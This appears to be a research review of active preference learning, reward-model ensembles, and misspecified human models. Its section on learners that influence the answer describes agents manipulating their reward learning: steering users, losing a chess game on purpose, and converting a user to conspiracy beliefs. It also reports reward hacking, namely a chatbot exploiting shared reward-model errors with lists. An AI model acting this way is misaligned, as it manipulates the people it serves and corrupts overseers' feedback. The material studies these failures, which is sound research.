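Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error of a misspecified learner into three parts. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best prediction the model class allows, and f̂ the prediction the learner has reached. Averaged over the inputs that will occur in use,

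error = E[ (f̄ − f*)² ] + E[ (f̂ − f̄)² ] + 2 E[ (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄) ]

The misspecification bias, (f̄ − f*)², is the same whatever data the learner collects. The estimation bias, (f̂ − f̄)², measures how far the learner's prediction is from the best available one. The last term, error amplification, can be positive or negative. Suppose the truth at some input is 10 and the best available prediction is 8. A learner that predicts 7 has a squared error of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, while one that predicts 9 has a squared error of 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. Both are one unit from the best available prediction, but the second learner's error is toward the truth, so it partly cancels the model's error.

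R-IDeA multiplies three scores for each possible observation. The first is expected information gain. The second is higher when the observation would make the chosen inputs more like those expected in use. The third is meant to identify inputs where new data would offset the model's error. Because f* and f̄ are unknown, R-IDeA trains a second model to fit the data while differing from the first. The third score is high where the two models are far apart.

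Tang and colleagues state that a large enough gap between f̂ and f̄ guarantees that an input has the desired property. This seems to need a further assumption, because gaps of the same size can lie in opposite directions. If the truth is 10 and the best prediction is 8, predictions of 4 and 12 are equally far from 8. New data would pull both towards 8, which is a large improvement on 4 but no improvement on 12.

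R-IDeA nevertheless had the lowest error in all three of the paper's experiments with misspecified models, ahead of random sampling, ordinary information gain, and a version without the third score. The tasks were fitting a line to a quadratic, locating sources of sound, and choosing when to take blood samples after giving a drug. In the last two, R-IDeA's data were less representative than any other method's, so some other property of the data must explain its success. In the line-fitting task, its advantage must come from a smaller estimation bias rather than a negative amplification term, because that term is always zero for a straight line fitted by least squares (the x² example splits into 0.0056 + 0.0278 + 0).

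The researchers leave open how to set the weights on the three scores, which affect one another. They also did not test the method on preference queries, where it would need to identify which comparisons will matter later.

### Predictors that overlook the same evidence

A learner whose model is flexible enough can still go wrong if its uncertainty estimate fails. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested ensemble disagreement on a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Their system converts each camera image into features using DINOv2, an image network whose weights stay fixed. A predictor then predicts the next frame's features from the last three frames' features and the pusher's position, velocity and action. Khan and Šiljak trained three such predictors from different starting weights. They also trained a probe, a small network that reads the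 block's position from the features, to compare disagreement with errors measured in pixels.

Under familiar conditions, the predictors' disagreement tracked their error one step ahead moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.56 over 9,400 predictions (1 means identical ordering, 0 means no relationship). When the predictors had to work from their own earlier predictions, as they do when a robot plans, the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step.

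Khan and Šiljak then changed the world partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an identical one without the change. These are the ratios for predictions one step ahead:

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Unexpected shove of 80 pixels | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| New lighting, same physics | × 1.04 | × 1.13 |

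On the slippery floor, the block kept sliding when it would normally have stopped. The error nearly tripled, but disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of these. The shove could not affect disagreement at first, because it was not yet in the images, but two steps later disagreement had fallen to 0.74 of its normal level. The largest increase came from the lighting, which had no effect on the physics. (The 1.04 comes from the probe misreading the relit images.)

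The features did contain evidence of the slippery floor. A small classifier given the same three frames scored a slippery run above a normal one 77% of the time. To test whether the predictors used this evidence, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion. Even while the block was sliding, the prediction error changed by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different run raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore responded to what the earlier frames showed, but hardly at all to how the block had moved between them.

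During training on the normal floor, the block moved only while the pusher was touching it, and friction never varied, so the current frame and the action were almost enough to predict the next frame. Three predictors that have all learned that the block stops when the pusher does will make the same wrong prediction on ice. The variance of their predictions is zero however far the block slides, and so is any information gain computed from them. An agent rewarded for disagreement would get no reward for visiting the ice, although data from there would greatly improve its model.

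Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not solve the problem, because predictors that ignore the same evidence will not disagree. This is convincing for predictors that differ only in their starting weights. It is less certain for predictors built on different image networks, which might pick up different evidence. The researchers list that test as future work. They expect training with varied friction to fix this failure, but not failures involving other properties that stay constant in training, because predictors can fit the training data without representing them. They prefer predictors that infer the current dynamics from recent motion.

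The difference between the predicted and actual features of the next frame did double on the slippery floor. A robot could use this increase as an alarm, but it can measure the difference only after acting, which is too late for comparing plans.

The study covers one task, and its three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model they copied. Their errors on new data were more than twice that model's. Better training could change how often the alarm goes off. However, the published model was just as insensitive to missing motion, so undertraining probably does not explain that insensitivity.

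### Imagined trajectories that return to familiar ground

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (*Biased Dreams*, 2026) report a related failure in recurrent world models, the kind that Dreamer and Plan2Explore use. They trained these models on four control tasks with five seeds each, and measured the disagreement among five one-step predictors. They then used each model to predict 50 steps and ran the same actions in the simulator to find the body's actual trajectory.

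Position error grew along the imagined trajectories, but disagreement did not grow with it. When a trajectory began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high and quickly fell to the level of familiar states. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions drift towards situations that were common in training, whether or not the real body would go there. In their comparison, an ensemble that predicted positions and speeds directly became unstable in unfamiliar states, and its uncertainty remained high. Their evidence for the attractor comes from plots of selected trajectories, and they present it as an observation that needs more study.

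Plan2Explore adds up disagreement along imagined trajectories, so this effect could make it undervalue a route into new territory, because an imagined route that soon drifts back to familiar states accumulates little disagreement. The same drift can mislead an agent seeking the task's reward. The models systematically overestimated future rewards, apparently because the trained policy did well in those familiar situations.

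Khan and Šiljak found no attractor in their system, where disagreement kept rising over 50 steps. But disagreement became a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. Both studies therefore support using disagreement for the next step and cast doubt on using it for long plans.

### Reward models with a common origin

Ensembles of reward models have a similar weakness when every member starts from the same language model. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, made copies of one pretrained model, gave each a new final layer, and fine-tuned them on people's comparisons of summaries. Choosing questions by the variance of the ensemble's predictions was not significantly better than choosing them at random.

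To find out why, they needed the correct probability of each answer, so they trained one model on all the human comparisons, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on answers drawn from it. The rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest they found. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that summaries given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that a system can identify which of its predictions more data would correct.

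Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and fine-tuning each one five times. When one reward model scored an answer highest out of several, reward models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate that answer, while those with different pretraining scored it significantly lower.

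Ensembles with varied pretraining were also better at picking summaries. With the largest models, their choices beat the original system's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. A larger reward model judged the summaries.

Varied pretraining did not remove the errors that all members shared. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to score well with one of these more varied ensembles, and about half of its answers became lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the human data were lists, and people had preferred them no more often than they had rejected them. Every reward model in the ensemble had made the same wrong generalisation. A system that asked people only about cases where its reward models disagreed would have been unlikely to ask about lists.

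Pretraining several large models takes a lot of compute, so ensemble members in recent systems often share even more. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps one language model fixed and trains an ensemble of small networks on its output. These networks can disagree about how to use the features they receive, but not about anything the features omit, as with the predictors on the slippery floor. A fixed model can still work well if its features suit the task. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including this one, and finds that none is best in every case. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that keep the model fixed improved considerably when it had already been trained to judge answers. The comparison measures accuracy and calibration, but not which questions each method would choose.

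Some safeguards assume that the error in the reward is never larger than some function of the uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) relies on this assumption when it makes an agent more cautious where its value estimates or its human annotators disagree. These results call the assumption into question, since the reward models agreed on the chatbot's lists even though the reward was wrong.

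### Wrong assumptions about how people answer

Even with a flexible reward model and well-estimated uncertainty, a system may learn the wrong thing if its assumptions about people are false. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person's choice depends only on how much they value the options. Suppose people also favour whichever option they see first, by an amount equal to a reward advantage of 1. If A and B are equally good and A always comes first, people choose A 73% of the time. The system then estimates a higher reward for A, and its uncertainty about this false difference shrinks as more people are asked.

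Showing the options in random order fixes most of this. When the options are equally good, people now choose each one 50% of the time on average. If A is really better by 1, people choose it 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average of 69% corresponds to an advantage of 0.8, which is slightly too small but still favors A. Eisenstein and colleagues took a similar precaution by having their language-model judge compare every pair in both orders.

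Reordering the options cannot correct a labeller's habit of favouring one kind of answer wherever it appears. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that simply copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers blamed time pressure, saying that hurried labellers had preferred copied sentences because they could quickly tell that these were accurate.

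A system can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who has no way to judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they value flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst, by their true reward, of the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot learns the opposite of what they want.

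How accurate the model of the person must be depends on the kind of error. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the learned reward if an adversary chooses the bias. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so better models should lead to more accurate rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming the usual noisy but rational person did far more harm than the irrationality did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they have not noticed a larger one further away. A learner that assumes they considered both will infer that the nearby reward is almost as good.

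### Learners that can influence the answer

A system that learns a reward while also trying to earn it may be able to affect what it learns, whereas in the cases so far it only had to discover fixed preferences. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 and being a doctor gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can get the larger reward by asking the mother.

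A reward-learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward function it expects to learn. In such a process, the agent may even take an action that is certain to leave it worse off under every reward function it is considering, in order to push the learning in the direction it prefers.

In the child's case, this incentive comes from combining the questions with the pursuit of reward. Expected information gain alone would not create it, because the child already knows both parents' answers and would gain zero bits by asking either. An agent rewarded for knowing its user, like the assistant that Wan and colleagues train, can have a different incentive. Real users' tastes can change, so the agent might increase its reward by steering someone with mixed tastes towards a type that is easier to recognise.

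Armstrong and colleagues show that a learner can manipulate the learning process even if its actions cannot change the average reward function it expects to learn, so forbidding such changes is not a sufficient safeguard. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the average reward function stays the same. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

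They therefore propose the stricter condition that the reward depend only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot affect. If the parents are certain to agree, for instance, asking either one only reveals which career is right. They also describe a way to make any learning process meet this condition, but it requires some fact about what the person wants that the system's behaviour does not affect. There may be no such fact in a long relationship with an assistant.

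*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when preferences change. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. He values the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer who values each later one at +100. If the system scores each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, three exposures are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so its best policy is to convert him.

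If the system learns Bob's preferences once and then fixes them, it gets no reward for changing his mind, but the result depends on when it asked. If it asked when he already believed in conspiracy theories, it would keep showing them to him even if he later stopped believing them. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while the user still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns.

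Making the system plan over a shorter period can reduce its incentive to influence people, but it can also create incentives for other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of the system's goal when preferences change. Each either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations.

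## Does choosing questions actively beat asking at random?

Choosing questions at random takes almost no computation and doesn't rely on a model that could be wrong. It has been competitive with ordinary information gain in Lindner and colleagues' corridor, with ensemble variance in Gleave and Irving's experiments, and with PreferenceEKF. Choosing questions actively reportedly cut the number of labels needed tenfold in one recent trial with language models, but gave no consistent gain in another.

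### Early trials with robots and games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, sampled ten times as many pairs of short clips as they needed and asked about the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most. They compared this rule with random choice, using 700 simulated answers per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. They reported that the rule, which they called "a crude approximation", made performance worse on some tasks.

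Asking every question at the start of training hurt performance more clearly. The reward model learned only part of the task because its training data didn't cover the agent's later behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, compares choosing questions at random with choosing them by the entropy of one model's prediction, by ensemble disagreement, or by versions of both that also spread the questions out. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses disagreement on the grounds that it reliably gave the best policies of these methods. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), however, disagreement helped on some robot tasks, particularly opening a drawer,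 and made no difference on others.

The benefit also depends on how many answers the system already has. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) starts with 25, 50 or 100 comparisons of a simulated cheetah's recorded behaviour. Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement beat choosing at random in all three cases, but the gap was largest at 50. According to the paper, 25 comparisons are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward model without actively chosen questions.

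How much behaviour a question shows can matter more than how the system picks the question. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed gave a modest gain over random choice, and the amount of behaviour in each clip had a bigger effect. Christiano and colleagues also found longer clips more helpful per question, though less helpful per frame. Beyond a certain length, the time people needed to judge a clip rose in proportion to its length, so long clips look better when compared at a fixed number of questions than at a fixed amount of human time.

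### How much of a tenfold saving comes from the questions?

The largest reported saving comes from a team at Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters to give responses that people prefer. Their method repeats these steps:

1. For each of 64 prompts, the current language model writes sixteen responses, which can form 120 pairs.
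2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all attached to one larger reward model, predicts which response a person would choose from each pair.
3. The program asks about the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across the ensemble.
4. It updates the reward model with the 64 answers, and then updates the language model using the new rewards.

With fewer than 20,000 answers, this method matched the win rate of offline training on 200,000. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that a judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's.

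The offline method differs in two ways. It gets all its responses from the starting model, so its questions never reflect what the language model has learned since, and it asks about random pairs. To separate the two effects, we need the paper's online baseline, which also writes sixteen responses and updates both models after every 64 prompts but asks about two responses picked at random. If this baseline needs N answers to reach the same win rate, the tenfold saving splits into

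(200,000 / N) × (N / 20,000)

where the first factor comes from online training and the second from the choice of questions. If N were 50,000, for example, the factors would be 4 and 2.5. Asghari and colleagues plot the online baseline's win rate but do not state N. They write that both parts bring "enormous gains", and put the savings in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times. The tenfold figure is therefore not the benefit of active questions over random ones, which must be smaller if online training helps at all.

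The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at one million answers. This is an extrapolation from the curve

win rate = 1 − ½ (n / a)^(−b)

where n is the number of answers and the researchers fit a and b separately for each method. It requires predicting how offline training would do with a billion answers, 5,000 times as many as it matched in the experiment. For the saving to grow from 10 at 20,000 answers to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the active method as for the offline one. If the ratio were 2.0, the projected saving would be only 500.

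This experiment used simulated answers instead of human ones. For each pair, a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, gave the probability of each choice, and the program sampled an answer from those probabilities. The simulated answers therefore followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the learner assumed, and the same simulator judged the win rates. Real people fit that model less well, so the saving might be smaller with human answers.

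Asghari and colleagues, who include Van Roy, call their method information-directed exploration. It maximises variance, which approximates information gain when the networks' predictions are close together. It does not use the ratio of squared regret to information that Russo and Van Roy proposed. Leaving out regret is reasonable when the only expense of a poor response is labelling it, but would be less reasonable if customers had to read the responses.

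Part of the gain may come from avoiding pairs of responses that mean the same thing, as one of the paper's examples suggests. Asked whether a comment is positive or negative, the language model wrote both "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The ensemble's predictions varied least for that pair and most for "positive" against "Neutral." If twelve of the sixteen responses say "positive" and four say "neutral", only 48 of the 120 pairs contain a real difference, so a random question has a 60% chance of comparing two equivalent answers. With fifteen and one, the chance is 88%. A rule that only avoided duplicates would get some of this benefit without estimating uncertainty.

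### A trial with no consistent gain

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared active and random choice on four open models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. They trained them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

as the reward of response y to prompt x. Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. Training adjusts π so that these rewards predict the labels under the Bradley-Terry model. The trial used the online version, in which the current model keeps writing new responses to compare.

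The active rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy in the model's responses, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in r. Neither step measures information gain. High entropy may only mean a prompt has many good answers, and a large difference in r means the model already predicts the label confidently. At a difference of 3, it is 95% confident, so the expected information gain is at most 0.28 bits.

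These are some of the results, averaged over three runs. The accuracy columns show the change on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
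| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Following instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

In the harmlessness tests, active and random choice each had the higher win rate in six of the twelve combinations of judge and model. In the instruction-following tests, random choice had the higher win rate in six of nine.

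The large drops in accuracy come from runs in which the model collapsed. In one example with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero after 500 training steps, while the win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues consider protection against such collapses the clearest benefit of active choice, because Gemma-2B kept its accuracy in the harmlessness tests when the rule chose the pairs.

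This evidence is weak. For Gemma-2B with Beaver and random choice, the average loss of 9.6 points has a standard deviation of 15.9, which is about what we would see if one of three runs lost 28 points and the other two hardly changed. The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern, with the loss under active choice. Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods when it learned to follow instructions with the Skywork judge.

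### A score closer to information gain

Another trial suggests that the weakness lies in this particular rule. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier method that also combines entropy with differences in estimated reward. It worked well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random choice on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues suggest that large differences are useful early in training, when they often reveal mistakes in the estimated reward, but later mostly mark pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

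Their own score is

√( gᵀ V⁻¹ g ), with g = ∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂)

where ∇r is the gradient of DPO's reward with respect to the model's weights, and V is the sum of ggᵀ over the pairs chosen so far. If the reward were linear in the weights and V⁻¹ were the covariance of a Gaussian posterior, the score would be the standard deviation of the difference in reward between the two responses. With equal noise in every answer, expected information gain rises with this standard deviation. The program adds each chosen pair to V immediately, which lowers the score of similar pairs in the same batch.

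The full gradients are too large to store, so the program computes them only for a small set of added weights and uses a random projection to reduce each one to 8,192 numbers. It also scales the gradients to equal length. Lin and colleagues give conflicting reasons for the scaling, saying in one place that unscaled gradients favour short responses and in another that such gradients favour long ones. Scaling helped on question answering but made little difference on summarisation.

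In each round, a model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 3,000 pairs. Each method chose 50 pairs, and a reward model trained on human preferences labelled them. Models trained on ActiveDPO's choices generally earned the highest average reward across Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, on summaries and long answers, though in one case the methods' rewards had nearly converged by the last round. The same reward model supplied the labels and the final scores. Lin and colleagues expect the choice of method to matter less for larger models and noisier data.

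### Learning to judge and learning to write

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares many selection rules in one pipeline, which makes it the clearest evidence on the choice of score. Thirty language models respond to each prompt, a rule picks one pair, and another language model labels it. The researchers then use the labelled pairs both to train a reward model and to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with DPO. The table shows gains over the starting model on standard benchmarks, in percentage points:

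| Rule | What it picks | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain choice probability | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
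| DeltaQwen | A large model's response and a small model's, without a label | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The researchers treat differences of at least 0.8 points for the chatbot and 2 for the reward model as significant. By that standard, asking about the most uncertain pair was worse than random choice for training the chatbot and no better for training the reward model. The two rules based on gaps in quality did well at both. The chatbot did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules than with 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

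DPO learns what the judge prefers from each pair's label and uses the responses as examples of what to write and what to avoid. If both responses are equally mediocre, the label may be informative but the examples are poor. Asghari and colleagues separate these two uses. Their variance rule picks pairs to teach the reward model. Three of every four pairs that then train the language model combine a response with a high predicted reward and one with a low predicted reward, and these pairs need no labels. An uncertain pair therefore does less harm than it would under DPO.

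This doesn't explain why choosing by uncertainty failed to improve the reward model in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. One possible reason is that its responses came from thirty different language models. These probably vary more than sixteen attempts by one model, which can include many near-duplicates, so a random pair is more useful. Oh and colleagues argue that the current model's own responses are already varied enough for random choice to work well, but the sentiment question shows that this depends on the prompt.

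The ensembles also differ. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses an ensemble on top of a fixed language model, while Asghari and colleagues keep training the network beneath theirs. They also add a different fixed random network to each member so that the members' predictions still differ where there is little data. No trial has changed the pool and the ensemble separately, so how much each contributes to the difference in results is unknown.

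The training method matters too. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, random pairs did very well with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, but only with large datasets. DeltaQwen, the best rule for DPO, did much worse with both alternatives.

### Choosing prompts by the spread in quality

A system can also choose which prompts to use. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, generate five responses to each prompt and compute

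PVar(x) = average over pairs of ( p(y_i over y_j) − ½ )²

where p comes from a fixed reward model. Despite its name, preference variance differs from the ensemble variance that Asghari and colleagues use, which measures how much many reward models disagree about one pair. PVar measures how much one reward model's predictions vary across many pairs. A high value indicates that the responses differ in quality, even if the system is sure which is best, so the method resembles the rules that look for quality gaps.

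Guo and colleagues prove that the size of DPO's update for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of PVar, when PVar is computed with DPO's own reward. Prompts with very low PVar can therefore produce only small updates, but the bound doesn't guarantee that prompts with high PVar will produce large ones.

They trained separate models on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, a random half, and the half with the lowest. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, after a correction for response length:

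| Model | Prompts | Highest PVar | Random | Lowest PVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The gain over random prompts ranges from 0.2 to 3.4 points. In all these runs, the reward model also decided which response was better.

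A more striking result comes from training on UltraFeedback's original labels. The tenth of the prompts with the highest PVar gave an uncorrected win rate of 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% for the full dataset. However, Guo and colleagues did not test a random tenth, so the result may show mainly that the dataset is larger than necessary. They also call the labels human, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* describes the dataset as synthetic, with a language model as the judge. PVar also needs a working reward model before selection begins, so any estimate of the labels saved should account for those used to train that model.

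### When close calls are worth asking about

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend asking about close calls, which seems to contradict the results for quality gaps. Their goal is a reward model that predicts the preferred response in every pair. For each pair, they compute an estimated difference in reward and a confidence interval around it, and choose the pair with the highest value of

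half-width of the interval − |estimated difference|

Suppose one pair of responses has an estimated difference of 3, give or take 2, and another has 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is more uncertain, but its interval lies entirely above zero, so the preferred response is already clear. Subtracting each estimated difference from its uncertainty gives scores of −1 and 0.3, so the program queries the second pair.

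Standard designs based only on the width would select the first. Zhao and Jun analyse d unrelated comparisons, where the difference in reward is a small number ε for one comparison and 1 for the rest. A width-based rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels to get every preference right, while their rule needs about d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200.

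The main experiment used recorded human choices from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The reward model was a single linear layer on top of a fixed Gemma 2 model, and the program chose 50 pairs at a time. Zhao and Jun's rule led to more accurate predictions of unseen choices than random selection and four other active methods, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. D-optimal design, which aims to reduce overall uncertainty about the weights, did well early but later levelled off. Always asking about the pair with the smallest estimated difference started slowly but eventually caught up.

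They also had the reward models pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models judged the picks and on average favoured those made with the new rule, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Zhao and Jun disagree with *ActiveUltraFeedback* largely because their goal is different. They count every wrongly ordered pair as an equal mistake, but confusing two responses of nearly equal value makes a chatbot almost no worse. Even for their goal, closeness alone is a poor basis for choosing questions. In a simulation with 60 easy comparisons and 40 close ones, always asking about the closest did much worse than random selection, because the close comparisons were too similar to each other and gave the learner little information about the easy ones. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained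 on it.

### What a saved label is worth

Suppose that active choice reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of s. It lowers the total cost if

extra computing cost per label < (s − 1) × price of a label

In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents each. Computing for training cost about $25. If active choice saved a sixth of the labels (s = 1.2), it could add at most 0.14 cents of computing per label before the extra computing cost more than the labels it saved. If an expert takes three minutes per label and is paid $100 an hour, each label costs $5, and the same saving would justify up to $1 of extra computing per label.

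Oh and colleagues found that each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random choice. On a processor that rents for $3 an hour, the extra time would cost about 14 cents per cycle, which is the price of 20 labels in the Atari experiments and far less than that of one expert's judgement. The stronger argument against their rule is that it did not consistently save labels to offset even this small cost.

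How much extra computation active selection needs depends on what the system would compute anyway. Asghari and colleagues' ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters, and their random baseline also generates sixteen responses per prompt, so choosing the pair adds little. ActiveDPO computes gradients for 3,000 candidate pairs to choose 50. *ActiveUltraFeedback* generates responses from thirty models for every prompt and reports that the savings are mainly in labels.

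In most of the language-model trials, another model supplied the labels. Such labels are cheap, so a developer using them could often label many more random pairs for what it would cost to choose better ones. Active choice could help most where experts have to supply the labels, but none of these trials collected new answers from people.
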